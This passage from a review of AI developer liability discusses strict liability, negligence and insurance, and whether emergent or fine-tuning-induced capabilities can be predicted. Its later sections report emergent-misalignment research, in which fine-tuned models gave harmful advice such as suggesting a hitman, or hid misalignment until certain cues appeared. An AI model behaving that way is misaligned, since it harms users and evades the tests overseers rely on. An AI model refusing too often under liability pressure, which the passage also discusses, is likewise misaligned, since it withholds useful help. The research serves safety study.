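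## The view that fault is the wrong test

A third group of writers would stop asking whether the developer was at fault. If the assistant's advice poisoned the pharmacy patient, she would receive compensation whether or not a careful developer would have found the problem first. Some of these writers would make the developer pay, and others would rely on insurance or a fund.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

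American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) calls an activity *abnormally dangerous* if it meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

The first condition still requires foreseeability, but courts apply that requirement to the activity as a whole. A blaster can't escape liability by showing that nobody could have predicted where a particular rock would land.

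AI developers would have trouble denying that their work carries some foreseeable risk. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do, for good or ill. Victims then wouldn't have to prove negligence. This argument helps to show that some risk is foreseeable, but does less to show that the risk is highly significant, because a developer can expect surprises without conceding that they are likely to injure anyone.

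Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his argument on a known danger. Leading models can break into computer systems, and no safeguard against this is perfect. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full sum from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires. Porcaro admits that the doctrine of ultrahazardous (or abnormally dangerous) activities has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, which makes stolen data a difficult case.

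Ramakrishnan sees two more legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. And as more companies build highly capable models, it will be harder to argue that developing one is uncommon.

The pharmacy patient would probably gain nothing from this doctrine. Chatbots are in common use, and answering questions about medicines isn't highly dangerous when the developer takes reasonable care. Even if a court decided that releasing the underlying model was abnormally dangerous because it could hack into power stations, the developer would be liable, as Weil describes the rule, only for foreseeable harms that arise from the inherent danger of the activity. A wrong dose doesn't arise from the model's ability to hack.

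### Weil's case against negligence

Weil thinks courts examine too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Strict liability would give that developer a reason to delay the release until better safeguards existed.

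In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this argument to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". He says negligence law can't deal with them, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Weil therefore accepts much of the argument for excusing developers as a description of negligence law, but concludes that the law should change.

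Strict liability has its own limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore add *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation, when an accident suggests that something much worse could have happened. In his example, an AI system recruiting for a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company responsible would pay for those injuries and for the risk that such a system might have hidden its intentions until it could do far more damage.

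The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose there are $N$ near misses for every catastrophe, and $M$ is the largest sum that a company and its insurers can pay for one of them. Punitive damages can then cover a catastrophe costing up to

$$H = N \times M$$

If $M$ is $10 billion, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a loss of $10 trillion, but ten would cover only $100 billion. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that with ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages probably wouldn't motivate developers to prevent the most extreme risks.

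Developers might also eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and says the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. But a court would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so setting the damages would reopen the dispute over $P$ in Hand's formula.

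### Insurance and funds

David Vladeck made an early no-fault proposal in 2014, mainly for self-driving cars. According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, he would let courts infer liability from the bad outcome when nobody can establish fault, which would amount to a court-run insurance system. He also considered making the cars legal persons required to carry their own insurance. A similar rule for chatbots would let the pharmacy patient recover damages without showing that the assistant was unusually dangerous.

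Henson would combine strict liability with umbrella insurance similar to that of the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits nuclear plant operators' liability for an accident and helps victims claim compensation. Weil objects that such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. A developer whose liability stops at a fixed sum has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) would instead require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, and put some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil described insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

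Erdélyi and Erdélyi call their compensation funds *AI guarantee schemes*, after similar schemes in finance. The schemes would supplement ordinary liability and pay when the conduct or the type of damage was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated. They reject strict liability partly because it avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it. But a fund that paid only for unforeseeable harm would still have to decide what was foreseeable. If the patient failed to convince a court that the developer should have foreseen the overdose, she would then have to convince the fund that nobody could have. It would be simpler to pay everyone who could show that the assistant had injured them.

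*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies. The companies' own money would be at stake, and the insurer would enforce standards, arrange peer review of incidents and pool safety research.

### Support in 2026

*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the idea had gained support after a series of incidents with AI agents. In November, *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) argued that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

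But supporting liability doesn't mean supporting *strict* liability. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability laws to new rules. Existing law mostly means negligence. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. That liability needn't be strict either. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they think AI is socially useful. Legislatures would probably have to do it.

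Kahn names three downsides of strict liability. It might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The third is plausible because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself. The pharmacy developer, for example, might sell medicines directly.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about emergent behaviour. He argues that a court can find the decision to release a model careless, even if nobody knew how to make the model safer. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In such a case, the precaution the company failed to take is keeping the product off the market. This is a good answer for a model with a large known risk, but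 the argument would help the pharmacy patient less, because the developer could say that the remaining risk had seemed small.

He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Each developer had instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Scholars therefore seem to favour the complete excuse more than defendants do. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who tried it would risk punitive damages, which may explain why none has.

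His main objection to general strict liability concerns benefits that developers can't charge for. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will probably make the model refuse too often, because much of the benefit of good answers goes to other people. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its choice was unjustified.

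Weil replies that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generous general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to refuse a particular question, and that a subsidy for each useful type of answer would be very hard to run. His argument is stronger, but it applies mainly to useful abilities that people can misuse. A malfunction such as a wrong dose benefits nobody, and he accepts that a carefully written strict rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem.

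His second objection concerns bankruptcy. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, add the price of each programme to the expected damages. The developer's own expected damages are lower because it can't lose more than $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
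| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. A negligence rule can improve on this. If the developer expects courts to accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it can spend $50 million and avoid liability, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million.

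Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but the incentive is too small on his own figures. Escaping liability is worth at most $100 million to this developer, and the programme costs twice that. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, as Hand's formula implies they should, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Neither rule produces enough care here, so Weil has good reason to want something extra, such as compulsory insurance.

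Ramakrishnan's third objection, about evidence, is that strict liability would at best partly overcome developers' reluctance to investigate, because proof that a model can cause harm would still help victims sue. He thinks it might also encourage risky releases. Victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which openly released model the attacker used, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep records. A developer may therefore prefer open release under either rule, but under negligence it at least has to worry that a jury will find the choice careless. Kahn warns that strict liability could instead restrict open-source AI. The result probably depends on how easily victims can trace a model.

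### When a malfunction is enough

Ramakrishnan admits that proving breach can be an unfair burden. His malfunction doctrine would let some victims reach a jury based on the model's behaviour alone. He gives the example of a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. A plausible but wrong diagnosis would not be enough.

The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor, gives Axios a similar example: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. The milder version of Ramakrishnan's rule allows the jury to infer carelessness but doesn't require it to. Under the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves it took reasonable care.

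Ramakrishnan's justification is that a serious malfunction suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a significant risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. This inference is weakest for emergent faults. If one dosing answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a 200-question test will almost certainly miss the fault, so a malfunction is little evidence of whether the developer ran one. A jury would still need evidence about the testing and any checks after release. The stronger version would at least make the developer supply that evidence, which is sensible because the developer has the records.

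### What remains of the duty to look

Under strict liability, a developer has no separate duty to identify risks, but it has a financial reason to look for them. It pays for injuries its model causes, even those a court would have called unforeseeable, so a search is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. If no search would reveal the flaw, the developer can still limit how people use the model, buy insurance or delay the release.

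| Proposal | What it leaves of a duty to identify risks |
| --- | --- |
| Strict liability | No duty, but the developer saves money by finding dangers first |
| Punitive damages for near misses | No duty, but a reason to look for catastrophic risks behind small accidents |
| Industry fund | Little or nothing if every company pays the same, and more if riskier companies pay more |
| Mutual insurer | A duty by contract, if the insurer's standards require testing |
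| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | The existing duty of care, with an easier route to a jury |

Ramakrishnan's call for regulators or neutral experts to check on developers before anyone is hurt applies whichever liability rule courts adopt. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disputes an earlier argument by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil's best argument is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so it makes sense to give them an incentive to prevent harm and let them choose the precautions. But a company that expects to go bankrupt in a catastrophe, or hopes that nobody will trace the harm to its model, may decide not to look for risks. A regulator could require the pharmacy developer to test its update for dangerous advice before release, and penalize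 the developer for skipping the test even if no patient took the wrong dose.

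## Can capabilities that appear with scale be predicted?

Unpredictability can excuse developers only if nobody can identify some capabilities in advance. For it to widen their duty, developers need only be able to expect surprises of some kind. Both conditions could hold for the same model, since a developer might predict fairly well how capable it will be overall without knowing which abilities it will have.

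*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, contrasts a model's abilities with its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, in curves called *scaling laws*. A company can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. But nobody could tell from that estimate whether the larger model would be able to add three-digit numbers or write a working program.

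Wei and colleagues published their collection of emergent abilities the same year. On some of their tests, according to Krakauer and colleagues, accuracy stayed at or near zero across several model sizes and then rose well above chance.

### The metric objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten correct *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in a row, and they give no credit for nine. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

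| Accuracy per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token rises by only 19 points from top to bottom, but the success rate goes from about one in nine to nine in ten. A researcher who plotted only the success rate would see a jump.

This explanation fits the three-digit sums quite well. If the model gets each of an answer's three digits right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Extending the first two per-digit accuracies on a logarithmic scale gives 100% before 175 billion parameters. That forecast would have been slightly too high, but closer than the 30% forecast from the raw scores. This is a crude check, since some answers have four digits and a mistake in carrying can make more than one digit wrong.

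Krakauer and colleagues mention another explanation for the jumps. Larger models predictably get better at learning from examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Many abilities that seem separate might come from these two improvements.

Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes studies in which sharp jumps in capability remained even when researchers used continuous measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

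The objection is also less reassuring to potential victims than to scientists. If breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will usually fail, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually succeed. The danger to the company rises suddenly even if the model improves smoothly.

The smooth measure could still have served as a warning to the developer. A developer that counted only complete break-ins can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, because it could have scored each step separately. Such forecasts get harder as tasks get longer. With 50 steps, a forecaster who expects 98% accuracy per step, give or take one percentage point, has to allow for an overall success rate between 22% and 60%. Someone also has to think of the task before anyone can measure progress on it.

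### Forecasting scores on known tests

Forecasts vary in accuracy even on tasks that researchers already test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that as few as 39% of the downstream tasks (practical tasks, as opposed to predicting the next word) scaled reliably, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls before it rises.

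*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites the more encouraging result that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple curve as developers add computing power. The share of tasks on which performance can be predicted probably depends on how much besides computing power changes between the small models and the large one.

Better forecasting methods also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its scores earlier in training and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. It also worked on model families that weren't in its training data. But a low average can include a very large error. If 65 forecasts were off by 1.1 points and one was off by 60, the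 average error would still be about 2. The method also needs earlier scores on the same task, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has started testing.

Some researchers predict abilities from a model's loss instead of its size, and Kendiukhov reports evidence that loss is the better predictor. *Small-Scale Experiments* goes further, saying that models with equal *perplexity*, a figure calculated from loss, reach equal capabilities, even when those capabilities are hard to predict. If that holds generally, an ability may surprise the first developer whose model reaches a certain loss but should surprise later developers much less. That would give some support to the first-report excuse.

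However, developers usually train a model further between teaching it to predict text and releasing it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that this later training often brings out latent abilities. As a result, models that used similar amounts of computing power can differ widely in ability. A developer that knows its model's loss still has to test the version it intends to sell.

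### Abilities that arrive at random

Two models of the same size can acquire the same ability at different times, or one of them may never acquire it. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They compared ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had different *seeds*, which set the random starting values of their parameters.

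In one test, models had to predict the next number in a sequence that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models succeeded, though at different points in training, and larger models generally succeeded earlier. The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

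The researchers traced these jumps to *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. In the copy saved just before a jump, they replaced the patterns of 16 heads with those from the copy saved just after. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the earlier copy lacked little else. A developer should therefore be cautious about a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability, because a small internal change may make the next version pass.

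Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial puzzles to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. The models could always learn puzzles in which each answer depended on very few of the earlier items, or on nearly all of them. Puzzles in between became harder as the sequence grew, and at 32 items the models couldn't learn them. This might eventually help researchers predict which kinds of ability will appear late, but ordinary language has no single correct pattern for them to look up.

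It is unclear how far these results apply to the models that companies sell. The largest Pythia model in the study has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the model that got 80% of the sums right. Luck also seemed to matter less as the models grew, at least on this task. The results are somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities. That claim may hold for averages over many questions, whereas the main Pythia tests each used a single prompt. A company that trains one very large model can't repeat the training ten times to measure how much luck affected the result.

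### Forecasting one named ability

A sudden change can still come at a predictable time. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at learning from context after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same point, these models developed *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "B" followed "A" before, the model predicts "B" after the next "A".

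Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when individual models would acquire induction. Earlier research had found that a simpler component forms first, an attention head that picks out the previous token. Howe therefore used the appearance of this head as a warning sign that induction was coming.

The main experiment trained 30 small models of the same design on the same artificial language, using different seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Models whose alarm went off earlier also acquired the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is an exact match in order. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. Tracking each model's loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the ability was already appearing.

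To check for false alarms, Howe trained another 15 models that couldn't acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off for any of them. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new models, half with a wider design and half with a different language. In 19 of them, induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window.

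Howe also looked for cases where the rule fails, and found some. In a language where the precursor was useful in itself, the alarm went off for all ten models that couldn't learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of the ability in the model's output at the same time. Halving the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each adjustment during training, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. A proportional rule did better, with the ability usually appearing after about 1.19 times as many steps as the alarm. All five models in a further test fell within the range Howe had set beforehand.

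The evidence from public models is less precise but agrees with this. In seven series of saved copies from three model families, the precursor appeared before the ability. One copy of OLMo-2, saved after a billion tokens of training, had the precursor but no sign of induction.

This is good evidence that some emergent abilities are predictable, but Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for the largest models. The method covers one ability, and most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. Large developers also train one model at a time, so they have no set of similar models that lack the ability and can't measure how often an alarm would be false. They change their training methods all the time too, and in separate experiments on other small networks, the alarm that best avoided false warnings stopped working when Howe changed the training method.

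If researchers found a reliable precursor of hacking ability, a careful developer would have to watch for it. Developers can't do the same for abilities that nobody has identified yet.

### The overall trend

Combining many tests into one index averages out much of the irregularity. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that the full AI research process has not sped up significantly.

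AI progress may not stay steady just because it has been so far. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. If that help becomes more valuable, progress could speed up.

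Such a change has happened before. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speedup came in April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A forecaster who extended the trend in AI capabilities in early 2024, without knowing about reasoning models, would probably have guessed too low. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. A straight line through those scores gives about 136 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and Epoch's longer comparison implies a smaller error.

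The measurements may also become less reliable. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organization that tests AI models, the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Developers could learn little about any one danger from even a perfectly steady index. If an index averages 50 tests, a model's score on a hacking test could rise from 10% to 90% while the index rises by only 1.6 points. A developer could predict the index almost exactly and still miss the rise in the hacking score.

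### How well experts have done

Experts can consider new methods that a trend line ignores, but some of their best-known forecasts have been too low. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI tests. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their first predictions with the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. It scored 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

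The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median AI expert put the chance at 8.6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects) put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Three tests can't establish that experts always underestimate AI, and none of them measured a dangerous ability. But in each case the forecasters knew which ability to ask about and were wrong about when it would arrive. In negligence law, that is a much smaller failure than not thinking of the ability at all.

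Under Hand's formula, even an unlikely risk can justify a precaution. Suppose forecasters give a model a 2.3% chance of acquiring an ability that would lead to a $10 million injury. The expected loss is $230,000, which would justify a fairly expensive precaution. Even if the forecast were much too low, it would still give the developer enough reason to act.

### Before training and before release

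Most of this research concerns predictions made before or during a model's training. If someone gets hurt, a court will usually care more about what the developer could have known when it released the model. By then the ability exists and a test may reveal it. Nobody could have said in advance when a particular Pythia model would learn to continue the repeated sequence, but one prompt could show whether the finished model had learned it. The third step of the excuse is therefore true of many capabilities, which nobody can identify before they appear. But a developer that released a dangerous model would still have to rely on the testing excuse.

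Forecasts still help a developer decide what to test. The developer can estimate the new model's overall capability, find out what other models at that level can do, and test for those abilities and somewhat more advanced ones. It can measure progress on the separate steps of a dangerous task before the model can complete the whole task. For a few abilities, it may be able to watch for a precursor. These methods won't produce a complete list of what the model can do or reliably predict when a known ability will become dangerous.

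The pharmacy developer gets little help from these forecasts. It didn't make its model larger, and it couldn't have learned from a loss curve or a capability index that training for shorter answers could change the doses.

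## Can surprises from fine-tuning be predicted?

A developer that fine-tunes a model can compare the new version with the working one it started from, which should make surprises easier to catch than when training a larger model from scratch. The best-documented surprise of this kind is emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Less than two years after finding it by accident, researchers have prevented it in one small model and can partly predict which answers it will affect.

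### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and his colleagues found the effect by accident while studying how much language models can report about their own workings (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In remarks quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley says the team had trained models to write unsafe code to see whether the models would then describe themselves as doing so. The team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. The models rated themselves much lower than usual, so the researchers checked how they behaved on other subjects.

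*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as the researchers expected. But it also told someone who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. GPT-4.1 later reached about 50%.

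The team then changed the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a computer security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

However, Owain Evans, who supervised the research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that some changes to the training hide the misalignment without removing it. The model then passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues.

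### What experts expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who didn't know the results. The respondents rated how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. Evans said in his announcement, which *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes, that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

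This was a sensible design, because people who know a result tend to think they would have expected it. Evans gave no figures, though, and described it to 80,000 Hours as a "little survey". The survey is fairly good evidence that the result surprised experts, but it doesn't show how far off they were.

It also measured surprise rather than probability. Suppose an expert gave a 2% chance that a narrow update would corrupt a model's advice on other subjects, and a 5% chance that a corrupted pharmacy assistant would seriously poison someone. The expert would be surprised if either happened. But multiplied together, they give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious poisoning, twice the chance needed to justify the pharmacy developer's $5,000 test.

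In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, two referees disagree about whether the result was surprising. One calls the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. The other says it shouldn't have been, because earlier research had found that a single direction inside a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests. A narrow dataset could plausibly disturb that direction and so affect the model's answers on every subject. The researchers reply that refusing a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to an innocent one. Their reply is more convincing, since their insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests.

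One commentator, Colin Fraser, had made the vaguer prediction that tampering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. The result still surprised Fraser, but a developer who believed even that prediction would have had a reason to re-test a model after changing it.

### How strong is the effect?

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The more sceptical referee pointed out that the other models originally tested scored around 3% or less on those questions. The researchers answered that GPT-4.1 did much worse, and that encouraging suicide is a serious problem even in a few percent of answers. That is a good answer for anyone who might be hurt, but the rate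 still matters to a developer deciding how many test questions to ask.

Replications have produced mixed results. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the original data. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-class version. That control had largely removed the effect in GPT-4o, but it didn't reduce it in this smaller model.

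Some of the variation comes from scoring. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for identical answers, depending on the judge and cutoff.

The largest comparison is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. They calculated each change as

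$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% after, $\Delta$ is 0.5, because the rate has gone halfway from where it started to 100%.

The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen's low score may not mean it is immune, because the training method left much of its unusual design untouched. Even so, a developer can't safely apply a rate measured on one model to another.

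It also cannot rely on the original eight questions. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new measure.

### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model misaligned, so the risk may extend to the pharmacy developer, which trained its model on short answers rather than bad ones. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers to other questions were misaligned. A second dataset, of odd but harmless answers about excrement, gave 4.52%. Both experiments repeated work that other researchers had posted on a forum in 2025.

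These rates were measured after fine-tuning, so they would overstate the effect if the original model sometimes gave such answers too. Gupta and colleagues use them mainly to criticize other research. If any unusual data can weaken a model's earlier safety training, a few percent of misaligned answers is weak evidence that insecure code has a special effect.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) similarly argues that some unexpected behaviour shouldn't count as emergent because it is just overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too literally. Scientists need that distinction, but an overdose is equally dangerous in either case.

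Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report a result closer to the pharmacy case. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. A developer therefore can't assume that an update is safe just because every training answer is good.

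### What researchers can now predict

Nadaf's main experiment looked inside the model, before any fine-tuning, for the source of the effect. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Nadaf had the model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the change in the speaker's description. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences pointed in similar directions. Nadaf calls the shared directions a *persona subspace*.

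Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. If $h$ is a list of activations and the columns of $U$ are the directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the model continues with

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the fine-tuned model, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions affect misalignment, at least in the one 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf studied.

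The method also stopped the model from learning what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which in this case was reckless advice on one subject. The experiment doesn't settle whether the pharmacy developer could use it to block dangerous doses and still allow short answers. Removing the directions after training got rid of only about a third of the misalignment, so a developer would have to suspect a problem before training starts.

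Nadaf also found an early signal. The first training step slightly shifts the odds of a harmful answer to each test question, and those shifts predicted the later ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the signal mostly reflected which questions were easy to influence. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than insecure code did, so a developer who used the signal as a warning would probably get many false alarms.

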